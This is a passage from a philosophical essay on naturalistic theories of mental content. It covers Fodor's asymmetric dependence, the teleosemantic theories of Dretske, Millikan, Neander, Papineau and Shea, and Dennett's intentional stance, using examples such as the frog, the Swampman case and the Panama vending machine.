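Horses affect people's thoughts partly by the way they look, which is a problem for Fodor's theory. Suppose all horses look the same and a person can detect them only by that look. If all horses changed their appearance tomorrow, they would no longer cause HORSE in that person, but anything with the old look still would. If the old look stopped causing HORSE, horses would stop causing it too. The link between horses and HORSE therefore depends on the link between the look and HORSE, and not the other way round, so by Fodor's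 conditions HORSE means the look rather than horses.

Fodor replied that there is no single look for the symbol to mean. People recognise horses from many angles, by the sound of hooves, by smell or because someone tells them, and they can always learn new ways. He thought that such an open-ended list could not figure in a law. This explains why HORSE doesn't mean any one look, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a problem remains. Even if the horse connection doesn't depend on any particular look, the looks would cause HORSE without it. If horses changed in every detectable way, each of the old looks would still cause HORSE, so the second condition would fail for *horse* as well.

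Fodor could say that a person would stop responding to the old looks once she found out that horses no longer had them. This is plausible, but finding out takes time, and he needs the dependence to be synchronic to exclude the dog's salivation. So I don't think he can use this reply.

A related difficulty arises with things that nobody can tell apart. People used the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, before chemists could distinguish them. If jadeite had stopped causing JADE in someone at that time, nephrite would have stopped too, and vice versa. Because the dependence is symmetric, the conditions don't assign JADE the meaning jadeite or the meaning nephrite.

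Aydede discusses a similar case, in which two isolated communities have different liquids that look and taste like water. Fodor wanted each community's symbol to mean only the local liquid, and he once suggested that a liquid doesn't count if it is too far away to reach. Aydede argues that the theory should give both symbols the same meaning, which covers both liquids, because members of either community would respond to either liquid. He thinks we should perhaps accept this result.

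### Unicorns

There are no unicorns, so none has ever caused a thought. Fodor replies that a law can connect two properties even if nothing has one of them. If there were unicorns, they would cause UNICORN, and this is enough to meet the first condition.

One might object that unicorns would have this effect only because people have read stories about them, so UNICORN should mean the stories. But Fodor can treat the stories as he treats Pavlov's bell. They explain how a person acquired her disposition to respond to unicorns, and she could keep that disposition even if stories no longer made her think of unicorns.

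The reply doesn't work for everything that doesn't exist. It fails for Vulcan, a planet astronomers once believed in, because laws connect properties, not individual planets. Aydede also points out that the reply conflicts with what Fodor said about the liquids. If a liquid that nobody can reach doesn't count, then neither should unicorns, which nobody can meet.

Fodor could instead treat UNICORN as a compound of HORSE and HORN, like the dragon put together from lizards, wings and flames. He took this approach when considering a further condition, that some Xs must actually have caused the symbol. But it fits awkwardly with his general view that the concepts expressed by single words have no parts.

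### Whether the dependence presupposes meaning

HORSE is presumably a pattern of brain activity that many things could produce, so it is puzzling that cows can produce it only if horses can. The obvious explanation is that HORSE means *horse* and the person mistakes the cow for one. But this explanation is circular for Fodor, because it relies on the meaning of HORSE, which the dependence was supposed to explain. Several critics made this objection in the 1990s, including Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa.

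Fodor replies that the conditions mention only laws and how they depend on one another, so it doesn't matter what keeps the dependence in place. He later said something similar about knowledge. A person's beliefs about how dogs look and sound help to explain why dogs cause DOG in her, but on his view DOG means *dog* because the connection exists, however it works.

This shows that the conditions are not circular as he wrote them, but it gives us no reason to think anything meets them. In the cow example, we judged that the cow would stop causing HORSE because it had only been mistaken for a horse. That judgement relied on knowing what HORSE means. Fodor could try to support it with physiology instead. Perhaps the person's visual system responds to a certain pattern of light, which horses usually produce and cows produce at dusk. This explanation doesn't mention meaning, but it makes the connections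 from horses and cows to HORSE both depend on the pattern of light, so the problem about looks returns.

### States that meet the conditions and mean nothing

Adams and Aizawa argued in 1992 that Fodor's conditions are both too weak and too strong. They are too weak if something could meet them without meaning anything.

Boiling doesn't mean *heat*, though it seems to have the dependence Fodor requires. Flames make water boil only because heat does, and heat would still make it boil if flames were cold. So the flame connection depends on the heat connection, and the dependence is synchronic. Fodor's third condition can exclude this case if we take it to require that the effect sometimes occurs without the supposed object. Flames boil water only by heating it, whereas a cow can cause HORSE when there is no horse around. Smoke lacks the required dependence on fire, since a theatre's smoke machine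 would produce smoke even if fires were smokeless.

A hoaxer's footprints are harder to exclude. Suppose someone carves boots in the shape of a bear's paws and leaves tracks in the snow. Hoaxers make such tracks only because bears do, and bears would make them without hoaxers. Fodor could say that the boots would go on working for a while if bears' feet changed, so the dependence isn't synchronic. He could also say that his conditions apply to symbols in Mentalese, which a track in the snow isn't.

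The second answer is better, as long as Fodor can say what makes something a mental symbol without appealing to its meaning. He would presumably say that it is the kind of state that the brain's computations operate on. But this gives computation a larger part in explaining content than he seems to want. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton 1997) describes his later attempt to reconcile computation with the view that content is nothing more than causal or lawful relations to the world. On that view, computation can help determine which states have content, but not what that content is.

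The conditions are too strong if ordinary thoughts fail to meet them. A surgeon could presumably cause HORSE in someone with an electrode, and the electrode would cause it whether or not horses caused it too. The second condition covers only things that actually cause the symbol, so this is no problem for people who have never had such an operation. But it would be strange if HORSE stopped meeting the conditions when the surgeon switched on the electrode, since the patient could think about horses just as well as before.

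### What success would amount to

Fodor claimed only that his conditions are sufficient for meaning, so symbols that don't meet them may get their meanings in other ways. This helps with PLUS, which is a problem for a causal account because addition is not the kind of thing that causes thoughts. The electrode and jade cases don't refute him, because a counterexample would have to be a meaningless state that met the conditions.

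Sufficient conditions for meaning would still be an important result. Brentano claimed that nothing physical is about anything, and Quine thought that physicalists should treat talk of aboutness as baseless. If Fodor is right that certain laws are enough for a symbol to mean *horse*, and a physical system could obey them, then something physical could be about horses.

This would not show that human thoughts get their content in the same way. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that Fodor can't confine himself to hypothetical thinkers who meet the conditions, and must consider whether the laws that govern actual thinkers depend on one another as he says. This seems right if the aim is to explain people's thoughts. It is also unclear whether there are enough laws. In 1980 Fodor denied that there are any laws about pencils as such, but his first condition requires a law that pencils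 cause PENCIL. He could say that this is a law of psychology, not physics, since he had long held that psychology has its own laws. He would then need to explain why psychologists can state this law without waiting for physicists to tell them what pencils are.

The conditions also don't specify how anyone came to have thoughts about horses. Evolution, teaching or a bolt of lightning could each produce a brain in which cows cause HORSE only because horses do, and on Fodor's account HORSE would mean the same thing in all three cases.

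## Dretske, Millikan and Neander on meaning as function

Fodor's conditions don't include anything about a thinker's past, but Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander think that the past makes error possible. On their theories, a state's content depends on its function, and its function depends on what earlier states of the same kind did that caused natural selection or learning to preserve them. Philosophers call such theories "teleosemantics", from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose. Fodor developed a version in 1984 but rejected it within a few years.

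### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Function theorists explain the difference historically. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, while the noise had no such effect, so hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood.

In the 1970s Larry Wright turned this idea into a formula, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. The function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. This formula counts too many effects as functions. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current through him, and he keeps gripping because it does, so the formula implies that the function of his grip is to conduct electricity. Neander's definition avoids this by requiring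 natural selection. A part of an organism has the function of doing whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so caused selection to favour that type.

A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. So the heart has in a sense failed, even though nobody designed it or wanted anything from it. Failure can also be very common. Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics* that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, yet fertilising eggs is what sperm are for. A standard based on what usually happens would give the wrong answer here, as it did for Karl, who had met only one fox and misidentified it.

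### From failing hearts to false thoughts

Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, explains why a theory of content needs such a standard. Describing the relation that a true thought has to the world doesn't distinguish a false thought from something that isn't a representation, such as a pebble, because both lack that relation. Functions can distinguish them, because a false thought has the function of standing in the relation but fails to, while a pebble has no such function.

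Dretske begins with natural information. In his strict sense, a state indicates something only if, given certain background conditions, the state guarantees that the thing is there. Indication, like Grice's natural meaning, therefore can't be wrong. Dretske adds that a state *represents* whatever it has the function of indicating. A state can fail to perform its function, so a state whose function is to indicate fire can represent fire when there isn't any.

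In 1986 Dretske applied this idea to marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards towards the north, so a bacterium that follows its magnets swims down into water with little oxygen, which keeps it alive because too much oxygen is poisonous to it. But someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead it up towards the surface, where it dies. Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and the bacterium seems to provide one. As Feser (2010) explains, the bacterium's state would mean that oxygen-free water lies in a certain direction even when the bar magnet has caused that state and there is no such water there.

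Dretske himself saw that the case is less clear than this, because we could equally say that the magnets have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field. They line up correctly with the field as changed by the bar magnet, so they don't misrepresent it, even though the result is bad for the bacterium. The selection history fits both descriptions, because the magnets helped earlier bacteria to find oxygen-poor water *by* lining up with the field. This is the same problem as with the fire and the retinas, since the state carries information about several links in one causal chain.

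Even if the bacterium could also detect the water by responding to dim light, its state might only have the function of indicating *magnetic north or dim light*. Dretske therefore suggested that only creatures that can learn new signs of the same thing, without limit, have states with determinate content. There would then be no fixed list of signs for the state to mean. Fodor said much the same about the looks of horses, and both replies are disputed. Dretske's requirement also implies that a creature can't misperceive anything until it has learned something, which is hard to accept for innate senses. He appears to have dropped the requirement by 1988.

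Science News' *Polar-opposite bacteria swim south in the north* describes a northern species of magnetic bacteria that swims away from the pole researchers expected to attract it, which casts doubt on the accepted view of what the magnets are for. A claim about function is a claim about history, which biologists can get wrong, and if content depends on function, they can get content wrong too.

### The frog and the speck of dirt

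A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move past it. Most of these things are insects, but a healthy frog will also snap at a speck of dirt. It is not obvious whether the frog has made a mistake when it does.

Fodor used the frog against function theories. Suppose that all the flies around a pond are small, dark and moving, and that nothing else there is all three. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would have helped the frog's ancestors equally. He concluded that we can describe the function either way, so it can't determine what the frog's state means.

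Millikan answers by looking at how the frog uses the state. She distinguishes the producer of a representation, here the frog's visual system, from its consumer, the mechanism that aims and fires the tongue. The consumer's function is to get the frog fed. The state's content is whatever had to be the case on past occasions for the tongue mechanism to feed frogs in the way that led selection to preserve it. There had to be food in front of the frog. Darkness, movement and light on the retina don't nourish it. So the state means, roughly, *frog food here now*, and a frog that snaps at dirt is wrong. The bacterium's state likewise concerns oxygen-poor water, because swimming north helps it only if such water lies that way.

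Papineau applies the same method to vervet monkeys, which look up when they hear one kind of alarm call, run into trees at another and look down at a third. Looking up helps a monkey only if there is an eagle, so the first call means *eagle*. Papineau argues that it would still mean *eagle* even if clouds and aeroplanes caused most of the first calls, because false alarms only waste the monkeys' time and real eagles explain why the call persists. This is a good answer to the disjunction problem, which is hardest when errors are common.

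Neander looks instead at what the visual system has the function of responding to. Selection can favour only sensitivities that some ancestor had, and no frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutritional value. A fly and a speck of dirt that look alike affect the eye in the same way. She concludes that the state means *something small, dark and moving*. The pattern of light on the retina also affects the visual system, so she has to explain why the state doesn't mean that. She answers that selection favoured the response to the light because it was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

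On Neander's theory, then, the frog that swallows dirt has represented it correctly. Frogs can still make other mistakes. One with damage to its thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand or even at its own legs. Papineau thinks the theory counts too few cases as errors. In his view, Neander wrongly assumes that a part of a healthy animal can't fail merely because its surroundings are unhelpful. The sperm example supports him, since a healthy sperm can fail to find an egg.

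The disagreement is partly about what we want content to explain. Neander wants to explain how vision works, and vision scientists usually suppose that the brain represents an object's visible features before anything deeper about it. If the frog's visual state represented only food, it would not fit this kind of explanation. Papineau thinks we attribute content mainly to explain success. Someone who believes there are lobsters in a bay puts her traps there, and if the belief is true she catches lobsters. Similarly, the frog succeeds when there is an insect in front of it. One could accept both kinds of explanation and let the content depend on which one we are giving, but then the causal facts alone would not determine what the frog's state is about.

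### Is food too much or too little?

Paul Pietroski invented a story in 1992 to show that Millikan's approach goes wrong. The kimu are colour-blind creatures, and the snorf hunt them in a valley at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu respond to red and enjoy it, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. The snorf don't follow them, so the mutation spreads. Since seeing red has helped the kimu only by taking them away from snorf, Millikan's theory implies that the state red causes in them means *no snorf this way*. But the kimu would walk happily towards a red flag planted among the snorf, and Pietroski thinks it is obvious that they see red.

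Millikan accepts that the state is about snorf. Papineau defends this result for a creature that uses the state only to escape, and adds that if kimu also used their vision to find apples or avoid blood, the state might well mean *red*. This seems reasonable. We naturally say that the kimu see red because we imagine them with eyes like ours, which serve many purposes.

The opposite worry about the frog is that *food* is not specific enough. An infected fly does a frog no good, and neither does a healthy fly if a crow is about to eat the frog. So perhaps Millikan should say that the state means *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. She replies that the visual system can't have the function of producing states that match this condition, because it isn't sensitive to signs of infection or of crows. This is plausible, but it relies on what the producer can detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of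 Philosophy raises the question of whether this departs from her original theory.

A theory of meaning as function must also say which of a state's useful effects fixes its meaning. Catching an insect is useful because the frog swallows it, swallowing is useful because the frog digests it, and so on up to reproduction. The state might therefore mean *insect*, *stomach filler* or *nutrients*. Papineau borrows an answer from Neander's work on functions. Hearts help to deliver oxygen, but if the lungs fail and no oxygen arrives, the heart has still done its own job of pumping. Likewise, the frog's prey-catching system has done its own job once it has caught an insect, even if the stomach then fails. Papineau concludes that the state means *flying insect*, which adds a third answer to the two already proposed. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* suggests that this problem has done much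 to persuade philosophers that naturalistic theories of content may be doomed.

Millikan's approach has one clear advantage over Neander's, which is that it can account for thoughts about the future. No future fire has caused anyone to think about it, but a thought about next summer's fire can guide what a person does now, and whether her plans succeed may depend on the fire. Neander offers her theory only for sensory states, so she needs another account of thoughts about the future.

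### Learning and Shea's account

Evolution can't have given each human thought its function directly. For example, no gene has spread because it made people want a new phone. Function theorists therefore allow other processes, such as learning, to give things functions. If an animal repeats a response because it brought a reward, producing the reward can become the response's function, much as pumping blood became the heart's.

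A thought that no one has had before can't itself have been selected for. Millikan answers this problem with the example of honeybees, whose dances show other bees the direction and distance of nectar. A bee may perform a dance that no bee has performed before, but the dance still has a function because selection favoured the system that matches dances to places. Papineau applies this to the thought that old tables make good toothpicks, which he doubts anyone had before he wrote it down. The thought gets its function from the system that builds thoughts out of concepts, though the concepts "table" and "toothpick" must get their functions from learning or culture.

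Nicholas Shea made learning central in a theory he published in 2018. He looks for three things in a system that represents:

- It produces some outcome robustly, which means in response to various inputs and in various conditions.
- Natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival has stabilised that outcome. Deliberate design can also play this part.
- The system produces the outcome by means of internal states that stand in some useful relation to the world.

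This useful relation may be a correlation, as when a state tends to occur if food is near. It may also be a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states match relations among outside things. Suppose a rat has a group of brain cells for each place in a maze, and the cells for neighbouring places excite one another. If the rat chooses short routes by following these connections, the match between connected cells and neighbouring places helps explain how it reaches the food. On Shea's account the cells can therefore represent the layout of the maze, but a match that the rat never used would not make them represent it.

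Neither a correlation nor a reliable outcome is enough by itself for representation. Many things correlate with a rat's brain states without mattering to what the rat does, and many reliable outcomes, like the beating of a heart, don't depend on representing anything. Shea combines the two by asking which correlations or correspondences explain a system's success. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that training can also give functions of this kind to the internal states of language models.

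Some critics think Shea's standard is too low, because a plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes already produces a minimally robust outcome. Others doubt that his distinction between systems that represent and those that don't has any explanatory value. His theory may also face the problem of the infected fly, since it too relates content to the conditions for success.

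### Swampman

Swampman, the accidental copy of Davidson that Fodor credited with thoughts, is a problem for theories that explain functions by history. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything. His heart pumps, but it isn't there because earlier hearts pumped, so on these theories it has no function, and neither do his brain states. He could talk to Davidson's friends in Davidson's house without their noticing the switch, yet he would have no beliefs about them. Davidson, who introduced the example in 1987, accepted a similar conclusion because he too thought that content depends on history.

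A function theorist can avoid this result by defining functions without reference to history. Bence Nanay proposes, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing whatever would help the organism to survive and reproduce. On this view, Swampman's heart and brain states have functions as soon as he exists. But functions of this sort don't explain why a trait exists, and explaining that was the original reason for saying that hearts are for pumping.

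Millikan and Neander still hold that meaning depends on history, and they deny that Swampman has thoughts. They compare the belief that he has thoughts to a natural but false belief people might have held in 1700, that there could be water that wasn't H2O. The comparison has a weakness, because chemists found that water's hidden structure explains how it behaves. Swampman has no history, but the structure of his brain would explain his behaviour just as well as Davidson's brain explained Davidson's. Defenders of the view can reply that biology has other historical categories. For example, an exact copy of someone's daughter would not be that person's daughter.

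It is harder to deny that Swampman has experiences. His brain is a duplicate of Davidson's, so a ripe tomato plausibly looks red to him. If it does, it seems to him that something red is there, and that experience is about something. A function theorist must say either that conscious experience also depends on history or that someone can have the sensation without representing anything.

Papineau now prefers to say that Swampman doesn't matter because he doesn't exist. On his view, teleosemantics is a theory of what representation is in the actual world, where everything that represents has a history of selection. He admits that if a Swampman turned up, the theory would be false. But Peter Schulte objects that even the possibility of a Swampman with thoughts is a problem for a theory that aims to reduce representation to selection. This objection has some force, because if having content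 is just having a certain history, nothing could have the content without the history.

Shea takes a middle position, as Landau and Keren explain. Swampman has no settled contents when he first appears, but he acquires them as he learns from what he does. This makes the conclusion easier to accept, except as it applies to his first few seconds. If someone threw him a ball straight away, he would catch it, and we would naturally explain this by saying that he saw where it was.

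### Malfunction and mistake

The main objection to function theories is that failing to perform a function is not the same as being mistaken. A diseased heart fails to pump, but it isn't wrong about anything. Adams and Maher, in an essay on John Haugeland, discuss his distinction between responding to something and recognising it. Someone can misrecognise a thing, but merely responding to what is there can't be mistaken in that way. A critic could say that the frog has only responded to the dirt, and that we are the ones who call this an error, even though the frog has gone hungry and selection explains why snapping usually gets it food.

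Function theorists agree that most malfunctions are not mistakes. On Papineau's account, a representation has the function of guiding behaviour in a way that suits some condition, and it is false when that condition doesn't hold. A heart has no such function, so a failing heart can't represent anything falsely. An animal can also represent something falsely when no part of it is damaged, as when a monkey gives the eagle call in response to a cloud.

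A false belief can still be useful. Suppose that most people overestimate their social standing, and that this helps them by making them more enterprising. The belief then seems to serve its function by being false. Papineau replies that it has two functions, just as large earlobes might help an animal both to hear and to keep cool. The belief raises people's spirits, but it also guides their choices, and for that it needs to be true. Someone who enters a popularity contest for the prize money, because she wrongly thinks she is popular, will probably lose. Papineau takes content to depend on the guiding function. This isn't circular, because he can describe that function as helping people to get what they want, without mentioning truth.

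Teleosemantics has more difficulty with a mistake that everyone always makes. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, uses the example of colour. Perhaps nothing has the colours our experiences represent, in which case they have always misled us in the same way. The monkeys' false alarms were different because there were also true alarms, which explained why the call survived. If no experience of red was ever correct, there were no correct ones for selection to favour. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, reports that Marc Artiga, who defends teleosemantics, accepts that it can't allow for the clearest cases of this kind but denies that this is a problem. His view may be tolerable for colours, but the theory still rules out in advance a kind of error that seems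 possible.

Critics also say that a mistake is something a thinker *ought* to correct, and that no history of selection implies that anyone ought to do anything. Function theorists generally agree that selection implies no such "ought". When they call functions "normative", they mean only that a thing can have a function without performing it. Having the function is a fact about the thing's past, and they think truth and falsity are facts of the same sort. Millikan also appeals to such facts in her answer to Kripke, who argued that nothing about a person settles which rule she is following. If the grey stuff on the ridge is mist, the judgement "fire" is false, but whether the person ought to give it up is a separate question. She may have a reason to because she wants to know whether to call the fire brigade.

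This answer is consistent, but it makes the theory less ambitious. The theory would explain how a judgement can be false, but not why its falsity is a reason for the person to withdraw it. A critic who thinks that being open to such reasons is part of what makes something a judgement will say that the frog and the bacterium never made one.

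## Dennett on meaning as what interpretation finds

Function theorists disagree about what the frog's visual state means. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) thought such cases may have no right answer. He agreed with Millikan that natural selection explains why creatures have states with content. But he held that a state's content is whatever the best interpretation of the whole creature assigns to it, and that two interpretations can be equally good.

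### Predicting a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett described three strategies, or "stances", for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer.

A person taking the **physical stance** predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, she could trace the effects of her opening move through every circuit until the machine printed its reply. Nobody would do this during a game, but a repairman takes the same stance when he predicts that a machine full of floodwater won't work.

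From the **design stance**, she ignores the physical details and assumes that each part does its job. If she has a copy of the program, she can work out the computer's move by following the instructions herself. Her prediction will fail if a part breaks.

From the **intentional stance**, she treats the computer as a rational player. She supposes that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, works out the best move, and predicts that the computer will make it. She doesn't need to know anything about the program, which helps when the program is complex. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance. The intentional stance is riskier, since the prediction fails if the program plays badly as well as if the machine breaks. It also often leaves several good moves that the computer might make, but it still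 rules out nearly all the legal moves, because most of them are pointless.

People use the intentional stance on one another all the time. According to Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, they first attribute to a person the beliefs she ought to have, given what she has been in a position to learn and what matters to her. They then attribute the desires she ought to have, and predict that she will act rationally in light of both. False beliefs need a special explanation. If a person calls the fire brigade about some mist, they suppose that she believes there is a fire, and explain her mistake by the mist's having looked like smoke from where she stood.

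### What it takes to be a believer

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that treating the computer as if it had beliefs works. By 1981 he held that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great variety. On this view, to believe that there is milk in the fridge is to be a system to which the most predictive interpretation assigns that belief.

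One objection to Dennett's view is that it would attribute beliefs to everything, even a lectern. A lectern behaves exactly as it should if it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett answers that this interpretation predicts nothing new, because we already knew that the lectern wouldn't move and chose its belief and desire to fit.

A thermostat is a harder case because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. One could say that it believes the room is too cold and wants the boiler on, but little about it suggests that its states concern heat. Dennett imagines adding abilities to it, so that it can see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December and buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes it harder to find another setting in which the device would work, until the only interpretation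 anyone can think of is that it has beliefs about the temperature of its room. He adds that we can never be more than practically certain of this. On this account, thermostats and people differ only in degree. The question of what a system's states are about now also arises for chatbots.

Dennett explains aboutness without supernatural ingredients, but his account is not strictly causal. On his account, an interpreter attributes to a system the beliefs it *ought* to have, and a list of causes doesn't include what anyone ought to believe. Dennett uses causes to explain why this strategy works. Natural selection tends to produce creatures that do what suits their needs, so an interpreter who assumes they act sensibly will often be right.

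### A vending machine in Panama

In 1987 Dennett applied this view to error, using the example of a soft-drink machine built in the United States to accept quarters. When a customer puts in a quarter, the machine enters a physical state, which we can call its accepting state, that loosely means "this is a US quarter".

Some worthless metal discs, or slugs, also put the machine into its accepting state. We would call this a mistake, but physically these slugs cause the state just as reliably as quarters do. The machine detects quarters, rather than quarters-or-slugs, only because its builders and owners want it to accept quarters.

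Now suppose the machine goes to Panama. American mints made Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. If a local company uses the machine to sell drinks for quarter-balboas, the machine's accepting state means "this is a quarter-balboa", even though nothing inside the machine has changed. It now makes a mistake when it accepts a US quarter, just as it would have made one in the United States by accepting a quarter-balboa.

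The first quarter-balboa the machine accepts in Panama is a less clear case. The machine may have detected the coin correctly, or it may have mistaken it for a quarter, as it would have a week earlier. Dennett follows Millikan in saying that the answer depends on why the machine is there. If the company chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, it detects them correctly from the first coin. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and later ones mean "quarter-balboa" once someone has noticed that the machine is useful and started using it to detect them.

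Even the company's choice doesn't permanently settle what the vending machine's accepting state means. Dennett points out that someone can set out to make a pocket watch and end up with a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. We can insist that it is really a watch because its maker meant it to be one, but we learn nothing more about the object by doing so. Similarly, once we know how the vending machine works, where it has been and what people have wanted from it, there is no deeper fact about what its accepting state means.

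Few philosophers would object to saying this about a vending machine. When Dennett raised the example with Fodor, Fodor replied that it was irrelevant, because artefacts have only derived intentionality. But Dennett says the same about people. Suppose an isolated tribe uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes, which is always methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, and they call it "glug". They are wrong if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gas made of carbon and hydrogen. They know no chemistry, and nothing they have said or done favours either meaning. Dennett thinks there is no fact about which one they meant, whereas a realist about content will say there must be one, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett would presumably say the same about "jade", for which Fodor's conditions also failed to pick out one mineral.

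The view is more plausible for "glug" than for most thoughts, but Dennett doesn't have to say that all content is this unsettled. The person who takes a cow for a horse at dusk might fetch a saddle and be astonished when the animal moos. We can predict this if we suppose she thinks it is a horse, but not if we suppose she thinks it is a horse or a cow. This gives Dennett an answer to the disjunction problem that doesn't depend on Fodor's laws. It works because she can do many different things with her belief, whereas the vending machine only accepts coins.

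### The dispute with Searle

Dennett's main opponent on original intentionality was the philosopher John Searle. Searle held that human thoughts have original intentionality, while a computer's states, like the entries in an encyclopedia, have only derived intentionality.

Dennett replied with a thought experiment. Suppose a woman wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and can do so only by lying unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. She can't rely on anyone to look after the capsule, so she builds a giant robot to carry it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps bargain with other robots that have similar missions. It will make plans she never thought of, and another robot might persuade it to abandon her. On Searle's view, the robot's plans would still have only derived intentionality, because it is an artefact built to protect her.

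But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes living things in much the same way, as "survival machines" for their genes. Our bodies and brains exist because they helped genes to spread, although we have since acquired goals of our own. Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived, so is ours, and that ours derives from natural selection.

Searle can object that our meaning can't be derived from natural selection in his sense, because selection, unlike a mapmaker, has no thoughts and so no meaning to pass on. Dennett agrees that selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he counts this in favour of his view. If every meaning came from an earlier one, nobody could explain how meaning began, so the chain has to end in something that represents nothing.

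Part of this disagreement is about the word "derived". If it means "borrowed from another thinker", Dennett hasn't shown that human thoughts are derived. But after a century of making its own plans, the robot probably doesn't borrow all its contents from its builder either. Dretske, who sided with Searle about existing computers, told Dennett that such a robot could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it couldn't have any when it was first switched on. Dennett replied that if learning can give states their own content during one lifetime, selection should be able to do the same over many generations.

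They also disagree substantively about whether thoughts have determinate contents. Dennett argues that selection leaves no record of what anything is for. Many animals, from fish to humans, have brain circuits that respond strongly to patterns with a vertical line of symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because almost nothing in nature looks like that except another animal facing the viewer. The circuit's signal might therefore mean "vertical symmetry", "someone is looking at you" or "predator, rival or mate". Selection favoured the circuit because, by detecting vertical symmetry, it also detected being looked at and the presence of a predator, rival or mate. McDowell objects that signals below the level of the whole animal are about things only in an "as if" sense.

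Neander and Millikan would each offer a rule for choosing between these descriptions, but, as with the frog, which rule we choose depends partly on what we want to explain. This supports Dennett's claim about simple states, but it gives weaker support to his claim about people, because a person can say what she means and change her mind when someone corrects her.

### When a pattern is real

If beliefs are what an interpreter finds, they may seem to exist only for the interpreter. Dennett sometimes encouraged this reading. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a 1987 passage in which he describes an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs. Yet in 1981 he had called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon". In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett tried to explain how beliefs could depend on a point of view and still be real.

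He begins with a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on, so the picture shows a series of bars. Listing the colour of every dot would take 900 bits, but sending the rule takes far fewer. If the printer has got a few dots wrong, one can add a list of exceptions. Ten bits are enough to give the position of any dot, so nine wrong dots would add about ninety bits. Each further error reduces the saving. If every dot is as likely to be wrong as right, the rule saves nothing, and the bars have disappeared even though the same program printed the picture.

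Dennett takes his criterion from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is much shorter than the series itself. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full list, even if no one has thought of that description. Creatures with different senses might miss the bars and notice something else, but the bars would still be there.

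To connect this with belief, Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off in steps. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell turns off. Someone could in principle arrange trillions of these cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer could then predict the grid by applying the rule to every cell at each step, or she could work out the best chess move in her head and expect the computer to make it. The second method is riskier, because stray patterns might drift in and wreck the computer, but it saves an enormous amount of work.

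Human behaviour allows a similar simplification. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement on Wall Street from physics alone. They foresee exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and Martians who don't see that these are all ways of ordering the shares have missed something real. This is a good reply to the charge that beliefs exist only in the eye of the beholder, because the pattern is there even if the Martians don't see it.

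The reply still allows more than one pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently but both predict her behaviour well for years. Brown's interpretation implies that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones's implies that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat his failure as noise, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted that she would order the steak. Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thinks this understates the problem, because Brown and Jones disagree about what Ella will do. He holds that both patterns may be real and that no deeper fact makes one of them the correct account of her beliefs.

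This is hard to accept in Ella's case. Dennett admits that a closer look at what was happening in her just before she acted would have favoured Brown, but he says that anyone who looked that closely would have left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. It isn't obvious why this change of stance should matter. If events in her brain show that she had made up her mind, they seem to be evidence about what she intended. Fodor would go further and say that the pattern in her behaviour is real only if her brain contains a matching pattern of symbols. Dennett replies that different processes can produce the same pattern, and that we can't infer which one is at work from the success of everyday prediction.

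*Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to realism, and proposes a stricter test. Under this test, a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can compute the interpretation under which the pattern appears. This would help exclude interpretations that fit only because the interpreter has supplied most of the pattern, as with the lectern.

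### The regress objection

Taking a stance looks like an intentional act. Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a chess computer has beliefs about the computer and wants to predict its moves. If she has these beliefs only because a second person interprets her, a third person must interpret the second, and so on without end.

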